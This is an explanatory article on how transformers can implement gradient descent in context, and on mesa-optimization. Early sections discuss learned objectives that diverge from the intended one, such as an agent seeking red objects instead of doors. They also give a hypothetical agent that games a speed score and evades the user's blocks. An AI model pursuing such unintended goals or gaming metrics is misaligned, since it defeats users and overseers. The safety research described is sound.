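# In-context learning as optimization, and whether an AI model can acquire objectives within a single context

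## What in-context learning and learned optimizers are

In-context learning is when an AI model gets better at a task because of material in its input, with no change to the model itself. The name comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process when people use it. Learning is often a kind of optimization, so a model that learns while in use may also be optimizing something. Some AI safety researchers want to know what such a model optimizes, and whether it could ever be a goal that nobody gave the model.

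### The model and its context

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training that do not change while the model is in use. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output: instructions, examples, the results of any tools it has called, and its own earlier text. A forward pass is one computation from the context to the next output. The new token is added to the context before the next pass begins.

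A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives this one: "hello->bonjour thank you->merci goodbye->". A model that continues with "au revoir" is translating into French, though the prompt never mentions French or translation. Without the two examples, a model could continue "goodbye->" in many other ways. The older way to get a model to do a new task was fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically needs thousands of examples. GPT-3's context held 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 examples, and its performance improved with more examples on most tasks that Brown and colleagues tried.

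GPT-3's training data included plenty of French, so the examples may only have shown it which of its existing skills to use, rather than teaching it a new one. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that covers both possibilities. Lampinen and colleagues take a broader view, in which any task where earlier material helps with later predictions involves a kind of in-context learning. This includes following an instruction, playing a role or working out what a pronoun refers to. The broader view suits agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, because little of what an agent reads comes as pairs of questions and answers.

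Attention is the mechanism that lets "merci" affect what comes after "goodbye". It is the core of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network multiplies that vector by three matrices of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *Transformers for scientific data* (2023), a review for astronomers, compares this to searching for a video. The query is what you type in the search box, the keys describe the available videos, and the values are the content you get back. Unlike a video search, attention returns a blend of all the values, with the best matches counting most.

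The blend takes a few steps to compute. For the token at position $i$, the network takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to and including $i$. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way.) It divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, to keep the scores from growing too large. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values in those shares:

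$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

If two earlier tokens get shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is $0.7\,v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$. Later tokens get no share, because the model must predict them. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are part of the weights and stay the same across prompts, but the shares depend on the context. A network with fixed weights can therefore treat "goodbye" differently after two French examples than after two German ones. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers, each working on the output of the one below, so a single forward pass can perform many steps of computation.

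### How training changes the weights

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, called the loss or cost. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes training as an optimization that tunes the parameters, or weights, to minimize this cost. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the method takes a small step in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Take a model with one weight that predicts $y$ as $w \times x$, and a single example with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. If $w$ starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is $2x(wx - y) = -16$. A step of size 0.1 moves $w$ to 2.6, the prediction to 5.2 and the squared error down to 0.64. More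 steps bring $w$ close to 3. Training a language model repeats the same operation on billions of weights, with a loss that measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Reinforcement learning is for tasks where nobody can supply the right answer at each step. Lehman (2025) likens it to learning a video game by trial and error. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; here a neural network computes it. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. One complete run is an episode, and the record of what the agent saw and did during it is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy's weights to raise the expected return. In a maze task from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016),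 the agent gets +1 for reaching a target, loses 0.001 for hitting a wall and loses 0.04 at every time step. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the target in twenty steps without touching a wall gets a return of 0.2, and one that does so in ten gets 0.6. The rewards therefore favor short routes without the designers having to specify one.

### Two loops of learning

Duan and colleagues designed their maze task to train an agent that would itself learn. The agent gets several attempts at the same maze, with the walls and target unchanged. Its recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, and that state persists between attempts. The network also receives the agent's past actions and rewards as input. The agent is trained to maximize its total reward across all attempts at a maze, and its internal state resets when a new maze begins. The best policy is therefore to explore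 efficiently on the first attempt and, after finding the target, go straight to it on the rest.

This arrangement is called meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it has two loops. The slow outer loop changes the weights over a great many mazes. The fast inner loop runs inside one maze and changes no weights. What the agent has learned about that maze exists only in the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs. Duan and colleagues call each attempt an episode and the whole series a trial. A language agent's earlier attempts stay in the context while it works, so one episode for a language agent is closer to what they call a trial.

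Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 in the same terms. The outer loop is its training on next-token prediction across a huge body of text, and the inner loop is the forward pass over a single text. GPT-3 doesn't carry an internal state like that of Duan's agent; it works from the text in its context. The other difference is that Duan and colleagues set out to train a learner, whereas GPT-3 was trained only to predict text.

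*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how neural networks combine known parts into new wholes, notes that the algorithm a model uses to learn from its context (the inner loop) can differ from the one that trained its weights (the outer loop) in its learning rate, update rule and built-in biases. So we can infer little about how a model learns from its context just from knowing that gradient descent trained it. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) stresses that in-context learning computes no explicit gradients when the model is in use, and that any learning mechanism is implicit in the network. That mechanism can still amount to gradient descent. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) recounts that trained transformers can carry out gradient descent on simple problems purely in context.

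### Optimizers that training produces

The vocabulary for a trained model that optimizes comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss, and so is a chess program that compares lines of play. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself, though it keeps water in the bottle very well because a person searched through designs and picked that one.

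A machine learning system can have optimizers at two levels. The base optimizer is the training process, and the base objective is the quantity it improves by changing the weights. If the trained model also runs an optimization process, the model is a mesa-optimizer, and the quantity that process improves is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so it means one level below instead of one above.) The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

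Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment has $N$ different situations, each needing its own strategy. Training has a total budget $P$ of optimization, which they measure by how many times a search can halve the space of options. Training can spend the budget on tuning responses in advance, in which case the benefit is spread over all $N$ situations, or on giving the model the ability to do an amount $x$ of optimization itself, at a cost $f(x)$. The model can put all of $x$ into whichever situation it faces. The best choice is the $x$ that maximizes

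$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. If $f(x)$ were $x^2$ and the budget large enough, the best $x$ would be $N/2$, so ten times as many situations would call for ten times as much optimization inside the model. The assumptions are crude, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, but it seems right that training a model to work out its answers on the spot becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. Language models and the agents built on them face extremely varied tasks.

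Programmers choose the base objective, but they don't directly choose the mesa-objective, because training selects a model for how well it performs and not for what it is optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" score equally well there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave this kind of case as a reason for defining optimizers by their internals, since two models can behave the same way in training and differently later. However, this definition is hard to apply. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise account of what an optimizer is, and that internal search may be neither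 necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

### An objective that the context settles

The concern in 2019 was an objective that training had fixed in the weights. The agent that seeks red things has that objective in every maze, and the maze with blue doors only reveals it. Hubinger and colleagues did connect mesa-optimizers to learning during use, and they singled out meta-learning, including Duan's work, as the existing research that came closest to producing them. They also described a model whose objective "points to" its own understanding of what training rewards, which it can fill in from its input during each run. In that case, the pointer is in the weights, but part of what it points to comes from the context.

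A further question is whether what a model reads and does during a single episode could determine the content of its objective. Episodes are now long enough to make this a practical question. *Agents in the Large* (2026) describes agent tasks that can last for many actions or hours, and Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that a model that starts with largely benign motivations may adopt misaligned goals in some contexts during use.

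A context-formed goal is one whose content comes from what happened in the present context and which nobody gave the agent as an instruction. An agent told to make a program run faster also has a goal in its context, but it is following instructions when it pursues that goal. Suppose a testing tool prints a speed score after each of the agent's attempts. As long as the agent raises the score by making the program faster, it is doing what the user asked. If after fifty attempts it keeps raising the score in ways that make the program slower, and finds new ways when the user blocks the old ones, it is pursuing something the user never requested. Goal drift is a broader notion, which *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective. An agent can drift simply by losing track of its task, without taking up any other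 goal.

Every output depends on the weights as well as the context, so no objective could come from the context alone. An experimenter can keep the weights and the instruction the same, vary the rest of the context, and see whether the agent pursues something different. But as with the French example, a change could mean either that the context supplied a new objective or that it only selected one that training had already put in the weights.

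## How attention can carry out gradient descent on examples in the context

The first detailed case that a transformer can run gradient descent during a forward pass involved linear regression, which means fitting a straight line, or its equivalent with more than one input, to known examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023, first released in December 2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues worked out weights that make a single attention layer perform gradient descent. They then trained such layers on regression tasks and found nearly the same weights. Their transformers were far smaller than any language model. They described the trained models as mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues' term from 2019, though other researchers dispute whether this counts as real optimization.

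### The construction

Suppose the context holds $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query, which is an $x$ whose $y$ is missing. A linear model predicts $y$ as $Wx$. With one input, $W$ is just the slope of a line through the origin. It is not one of the transformer's weights, since each context has its own best $W$. The squared-error loss measures how badly a given $W$ fits the pairs:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

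One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} (y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^{T}$$

so each pair contributes the gap between its target and the current prediction, multiplied by its input.

A transformer can't store the new $W$ in its fixed weights, but it can get the same errors by keeping $W$ and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each target $y_i$. This works because the error on pair $i$ after the step is $(W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i$, which equals $W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$. Gradient descent then becomes a change to the data, which suits an attention layer because it updates the vectors that represent the tokens.

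The layer that von Oswald and colleagues use leaves out softmax, so the dot products between queries and keys multiply the values directly. This is known as linear attention. As in any transformer, the layer adds its result to each token's existing vector. Each token holds one whole pair, with $x$ in some entries and $y$ in the others, and the four matrices in the layer have simple jobs:

- The key and query matrices copy $x$ and discard $y$, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs.
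- The value matrix computes the current error, $W_0 x_i - y_i$, where $W_0$ is the starting value of $W$.
- A final matrix, the projection, multiplies the result by $\eta/N$.

The $y$ part of every token then changes as follows:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)(x_i \cdot x_j) = y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

This is the change to the data that gradient descent requires. The same update applies to the query's token, whose $y$ entry starts at $-W_0 x$ and ends at $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$. Flipping the sign of the final value gives the prediction after one step.

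### A worked example

Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule $y = 2x$, and the query is 3. The initial weight $W_0$ is 0 and the step size is 0.4. The query's scores with the two examples are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$. The values are the targets, 2 and 4 (their minus signs cancel when the prediction is read out). The attention layer multiplies each score by its value and adds the results to get $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$. Multiplying by $0.4/2$, the step size divided by the number of examples, gives the correct answer, 6. Ordinary gradient descent gets the same answer by first computing the slope, $\Delta W = 0.2 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 2$, and then multiplying it by the query, $2 \times 3 = 6$, whereas the attention layer never computes the slope explicitly.

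If the pairs were (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same layer with the same weights would compute $3 \times 5 + 6 \times 10 = 75$ and predict 15, which is also right. So the layer fits whatever line the pairs lie on, rather than applying a stored rule $y = 2x$.

With a step size of 0.2, one layer predicts 3, half the right answer. It also lowers the two targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain with a slope of 1. A second layer with the same weights uses these reduced targets. It computes $3 \times 1 + 6 \times 2 = 15$, multiplies by 0.1 to get 1.5, and adds this to the first prediction to get 4.5. A third layer would reach 5.25. Gradient descent produces slopes of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which give the same predictions, so each layer acts as one step.

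The step size is part of the transformer's weights, so it can't suit every context, and training can only find one that works well on average. For example, if the context holds the pair (1, 2) twice, a layer with step size 0.4 would predict 2.4 for the query 3 instead of 6.

The layer optimizes an inner loss, which measures how well predictions fit the pairs in the context. The pairs determine which $W$ has the lowest loss. The layer's weights make that loss squared error, and no choice of examples would change this.

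### What training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would find them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer from scratch on random tasks with ten inputs and one output. For each task, they drew a random $W$ and ten example inputs with entries between −1 and 1, then computed the outputs without noise. They gave the layer the ten pairs and a query, and trained it to reduce the squared error of its prediction for the query. Every training step used 2,048 new tasks, so memorizing answers could not help.

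They then tuned the constructed layer's step size and compared the trained layer with it on 10,000 further tasks. Across five random seeds, the two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Their predictions also changed in almost the same way when the query changed. For a linear model, that response reveals the $W$ it uses to make predictions.

Two systems can reach the same answers by different methods, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as a layer with either set.

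The trained layer and gradient descent also both got worse on inputs larger than those in training, where a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots. The researchers then applied the layer 50 times in a row, though training had applied it only once. With full updates, both methods diverged quickly. With each update scaled by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily and at the same rate. These results would be hard to explain if the layer had learned a shortcut that only works on its training tasks.

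How closely the layer matched gradient descent depended on the variety of its training tasks. When the researchers reused a fixed set of tasks instead of drawing new ones, a layer trained on very few (the smallest set had 128) did not match gradient descent. A layer trained on more than 2,048 tasks matched it almost perfectly. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, which also links learned optimization to task variety.

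This setup is easier than ordinary text partly because each token holds a complete pair, whereas in a text the question and its answer sit in different tokens. When they are separate, an earlier attention layer can copy each $y$ into the token of its $x$. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on separated tokens, and it matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighboring token, which suggests that this layer had learned to copy and that the second performed the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long and worked only with softmax in the first layer. Later work trained models on raw sequences with no pairs marked out.

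The other simplification is that the tasks are linear. Transformers also contain small feed-forward networks that process each token separately. Such a network can turn $x$ into a set of features $m(x)$, and attention can then take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. The researchers tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten points per task. A trained transformer closely matched a network whose last layer had taken one step of gradient descent. Here the context only adjusts how the model combines features it learned in training.

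### Deeper models and curvature

Transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. The reason involves curvature, or how sharply the loss rises in different directions. If the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, plain gradient descent needs a step size small enough not to overshoot across the valley, so it makes slow progress along it.

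The trained models behaved like a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++. Besides updating the targets, each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{T})\,x_j$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number learned in training. This changes a curvature of $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large curvatures more than small ones. With $\gamma = 0.1$, curvatures of 4 and 1 in two directions become 1.44 and 0.81, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.8. A single step size then suits both directions better. In models trained with 25 examples per task, the researchers found a $\gamma$ of 0.099.

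A model that applied one layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones still worked. The predictions of a model with five different layers also agreed closely with GD++, but only after the researchers fitted a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer. Averaging this model's weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, and the agreement in predictions weakened far outside the training range. The evidence about the five-layer model therefore comes more from its behavior than from its weights.

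### Which algorithm a transformer learns

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied the same question using standard transformers, with softmax and feed-forward networks. Their paper, *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, was posted a month before that of von Oswald and colleagues. They proved that such a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent in a fixed number of layers. They also proved that it can do a step of ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large values of $W$. Then they trained models on regression tasks and checked which textbook method came closest to the models' predictions.

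The closest algorithm depended on the model's size. One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, the exact solution that gradient descent approaches after many steps. With fewer examples than input dimensions, many values of $W$ fit the data perfectly, and the largest models' predictions matched those of the smallest such $W$, which is also the least squares solution.

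When the researchers added noise to the data, the large models behaved like ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random $W$s. This is the best possible method for tasks drawn this way. To match it, a model must have learned during training how large $W$ tends to be, so its predictions combine the examples in the context with an expectation stored in its weights.

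Good predictions alone don't show which method a model uses, because every method that solves the problem exactly gives the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained small networks, called probes, to recover intermediate quantities from the model's activations. The probes could recover the sum of each input times its target, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need, from around layer 7, and the solution $W$ from around layer 12. They did much worse on a control model whose task didn't require learning from context. One would expect a regression algorithm to compute the sum before the solution, but several algorithms do so, and the order doesn't distinguish between them.

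Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, looked at how fast predictions improve from layer to layer. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, and read out a prediction at every layer. The error fell much faster than gradient descent allows, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The pattern fitted Iterative Newton, a method that builds up an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^{T}X$ (here each row of $X$ is one example) by repeating

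$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$$

and then computes $W$ from $M$. Each middle layer was worth about three of these iterations.

The worked example shows the difference in speed. There $S$ is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and the slope is $M$ times 10. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the predictions for the query 3 compare as follows:

| | Start | After 1 more step | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 0.2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
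| Iterative Newton | 3 | 4.5 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares it as a fraction of the right answer.

Fu and colleagues' result is closer to the gradient descent account than they suggest by presenting the two as rivals. GD++ already corrects for curvature, and von Oswald and colleagues note that its transformation resembles a rough approximation to the inverse that Newton's method computes. Fu and colleagues themselves cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Iterative Newton. In both accounts, the model improves a solution step by step through its layers, though they differ over how much each step improves it.

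### Why training would favor gradient descent

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, approached the question through the training objective. They proved that for a single linear attention layer, trained on random regression tasks with normally distributed inputs, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a layer that performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning means using different step sizes in different directions. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, the best step size in that direction is

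$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Directions in which the inputs vary a lot get smaller steps, which corrects for curvature. The second term in the denominator makes every step smaller when examples are few. With $d$ inputs that all have variance 1, the formula reduces to $n/(n+d+1)$. For ten inputs that is about 0.48 with ten examples and 0.99 with a thousand, so the optimal layer is more cautious when it has less data.

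This explains why von Oswald and colleagues' single layers learned to carry out gradient descent, but the explanation depends heavily on the limits of such a layer. Linear attention can only multiply and add the entries of its tokens, and a gradient step on squared error uses only those operations. A larger network can carry out many other computations.

Ahn and colleagues proved a weaker result for several layers. They showed that weights performing preconditioned gradient descent, or a generalized GD++, include points where the slope of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. Such a point need not be the minimum, and they showed that the loss can have more than one. In experiments with three layers, five inputs and 20 examples, training reached the predicted weights with a loss near zero, and these weights did not implement plain gradient descent.

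In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (2024), Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues studied looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. They proved that the best weights perform several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, provided that there are many examples per task and only certain entries of the matrices can differ from zero. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, they also proved that training gets close to those weights.

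### Softmax attention and classification

Language models use softmax attention and choose among discrete tokens, so results about linear attention and regression do not directly cover them. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax attention head (a set of query, key and value matrices) could not match gradient descent on their tasks. Two heads came much closer, because one could cancel most of the distortion that softmax introduced in the other.

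*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, October 2025) extended the construction to classification. In its main experiments, the context holds 100 points in five dimensions, each labeled with one of five classes, and the model must classify one more point, the query. The inner loss is cross-entropy, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct class. If gradient descent starts with $W = 0$, all classes are equally likely at first. After one step, each example adds to the score of its own class in proportion to the dot product of its input and the query, which linear attention can compute directly.

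Softmax attention replaces the dot product with a measure of similarity that falls off with distance, and divides by the total:

$$\text{class scores} = c \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x/\sigma^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(x_l \cdot x/\sigma^2)}$$

Here $y_i$ has a 1 for the example's class and 0 for the others, $x$ is the query, all inputs have length one, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Dragutinović and colleagues showed that this equals one step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a linear model of a much richer set of features. The division makes the step size depend on the context, with smaller steps when many examples lie near the query.

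Trained one-layer softmax models mostly matched this formula once the researchers had chosen the best $c$ and $\sigma$. They also did better than linear attention, where nearby points from other classes could distort predictions for small, dense classes. A version with a fixed step size was about as accurate as softmax attention but had a higher loss, so the adaptive step size seems mainly to help the model be confident in the right cases. In some training runs, the model instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their classes.

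However, a single step from zero is weak evidence for optimization, because the same formula also describes a weighted vote in which similar examples count for more. Statisticians have used such methods since the 1960s without calling them gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues point out the same equivalence for regression. They argue that gradient descent can be distinguished from a weighted vote in models with more layers, where each step further reduces the error left by earlier ones. Dragutinović and colleagues leave models with several layers for future work.

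Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, construct a transformer that performs many steps of gradient descent. They use two classes and a loss that grows exponentially as an example falls further on the wrong side of the boundary. The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the examples in which misclassified ones count exponentially more. Softmax produces these exponential weights and scales them to add up to one, so $L$ softmax layers perform exactly $L$ steps of normalized gradient descent, in which the step size does not shrink along with the loss. Zhang and Cao also proved that training can produce such a layer, but their training method uses the result of one gradient step as the target. Their proof therefore shows that softmax attention can learn the algorithm when trained to imitate it, but not that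 training on prediction alone would produce it.

### What an existence proof shows

A construction proves that a transformer with certain weights would run a certain algorithm. It does not show that training finds those weights, or that no other algorithm would do as well. Akyürek and colleagues say their proofs establish what is enough to implement an algorithm, though not necessarily to learn it.

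Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, gives a construction that solves regression without any gradient descent. For a line with one input, least squares has an exact formula:

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(x - \bar{x})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the example inputs and targets, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the targets. In the worked example, the averages are 1.5 and 3, $V$ is 0.25 and $C$ is 0.5, so the prediction is $3 + 2 \times 1.5 = 6$. Hagiwara's first attention layer computes the averages and the second computes the rest. Linear attention can only multiply and add, so the division is done by layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token's vector. Hagiwara also reports a trained model that uses this solution, although the training target was the least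 squares answer itself and a penalty pushed most weights toward zero.

Transformers with the same broad design can solve the same problem by gradient descent, by something close to Newton's method or by an exact formula. Which one a model uses depends on its size, its components and its training, and researchers have matched weights to a known algorithm only in the smallest models. Von Oswald and colleagues described their results as restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems. They hypothesized that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process and allowed that gradient descent might be one of many methods behind in-context learning. Other researchers have since tested the hypothesis on real models.

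## Optimizers that arise from next-token prediction alone

In the regression studies, the training setup required models to learn from context. Language models are first trained to predict the next token, on text that doesn't mark some tokens as examples and others as questions. Whether this training would also produce an optimizer is a separate question, and one closer to the concern of Hubinger and colleagues, who wrote about optimizers that nobody set out to build.

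In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers only on next-token prediction. They found evidence that these transformers use a gradient-based method to fit a simple model to the sequence so far, then predict the next token with that model. However, the sequences were made up of vectors of numbers, not words.

### How a sequence becomes a regression problem

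Each sequence came from a system with a hidden state $h_t$ and an observation $s_t$, which the transformer received as a token:

$$h_{t+1} = W^* f(h_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad s_t = C^* h_t + \text{noise}$$

The researchers used three kinds of system:

- In the fully observed linear systems, $f$ and $C^*$ change nothing, so the transformer sees the whole state, a vector of ten numbers.
- In the partly observed linear systems, the state has 15 numbers, but the transformer sees only five mixtures of them at a time.
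- In the nonlinear systems, $f$ is a small neural network with random weights.

The matrix $W^*$ rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. Every sequence had a new $W^*$, so a transformer could not do well by storing one rule in its weights.

A sequence like this contains its own labeled pairs, because each token is the right answer for the token before it. In the fully observed linear case, a good method is to find the matrix $\Phi$ with the lowest summed squared error so far,

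$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

and predict $\Phi s_t$. This $L_t$ is the inner loss. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4. It contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the same two as in the earlier worked example, and the query is the latest token, 4. The best $\Phi$ is 2, so the prediction is 8. Each new token adds a pair and changes the loss, and the transformer has to solve the problem afresh at every position.

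The one-layer construction for regression carries over if each token also holds a copy of the token before it. One linear attention layer can then take a gradient step on $L_t$ at all positions in parallel. Stacking such layers works less well than in the regression studies, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens, and each of those has been through a fit to fewer pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, in which most of the layers transform the query into

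$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^{T} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} s_t$$

Here the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the earlier tokens, and $1/\lambda$ sets a penalty on large values of $\Phi$. With the query in this form, a single gradient step gives the exact solution to the penalized regression. In the example, if the penalty is negligible, the matrix is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ and the query 4 becomes 0.8. The products of each input and its target sum to 10, so the prediction is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. Linear attention can't divide by 5 directly, but successive layers can approach 0.8. A simple version of the method goes through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which would give predictions of 4, 6 and 7.

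### What the trained transformers compute

Both constructions need tokens that hold neighboring observations, which the raw sequences don't provide. In transformers with seven softmax layers, the first layer learned to create them. A linear probe could recover token 49 almost perfectly from this layer's output at position 50, but the error rose quickly for tokens further back. The layer attended to the current and previous tokens regardless of their content.

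This binding of tokens also changed with the task, as the theory predicts. In the partly observed systems, one observation has too few numbers to determine the state, and it takes at least three observations to get 15 numbers. The first layer kept several earlier observations in these systems, and the probe error stayed low back to token 46. In the nonlinear systems, the feed-forward networks in early layers learned features similar to those that $f$ computes, which reduces the rest of the problem to linear regression.

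For the later layers, the researchers trained one set of probes to recover the next token and another to recover the transformed query. Both sets became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts. The next-token result is weak evidence, since the deeper layers of any good predictor should come closer to the right answer. The transformed-query result is stronger evidence, because a model would be unlikely to compute that quantity unless it was solving a least-squares problem. But a probe can only show that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

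The prediction errors also support this account. As the context grew, the errors of transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as those of the second construction did when run for three and seven steps, respectively. The researchers had tuned the construction to predict well, not to imitate the transformers.

The researchers could check the weights only in simpler models, which used linear attention and received tokens already bound in pairs. A single layer learned the one-step construction almost exactly. In a six-layer model, they could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy. But they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimization method, so they relied on probes and error curves for deep models.

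A rival explanation is that the transformers look up similar cases instead of fitting a rule. Earlier research on language models had identified a two-layer circuit that does this, called the induction head. Its first layer binds neighboring tokens, and its second finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and copies what came after them. Given the sequence 1, 2, 4, this lookup can return only a blend of 2 and 4, so it can't continue the doubling to 8. It also depends on softmax to pick out the best matches. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced softmax layers, one at a time, with linear attention trained to give the same outputs. When the tokens had enough dimensions, this made little difference in any layer but the first, which is evidence against lookup. But ordinary text doesn't follow a linear rule, so this result is only weak evidence about which method a language model would use.

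Linear attention may also be a poor guide to how transformers handle real sequences. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied regression prompts whose examples resemble their neighbors. If the query is unrelated to the examples, their theory for linear attention predicts that a prompt with $\ell$ examples is worth only

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

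independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise, and $k_2$ is 1 for independent examples and larger for correlated ones. Without noise, a hundred examples with $k_2 = 2$ are worth fifty. If the query also resembles the examples before it, as the latest token in a sequence often does, the error falls, and it falls much further with softmax attention than with linear attention. The theory doesn't yet explain this advantage.

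### When training does not produce an optimizer

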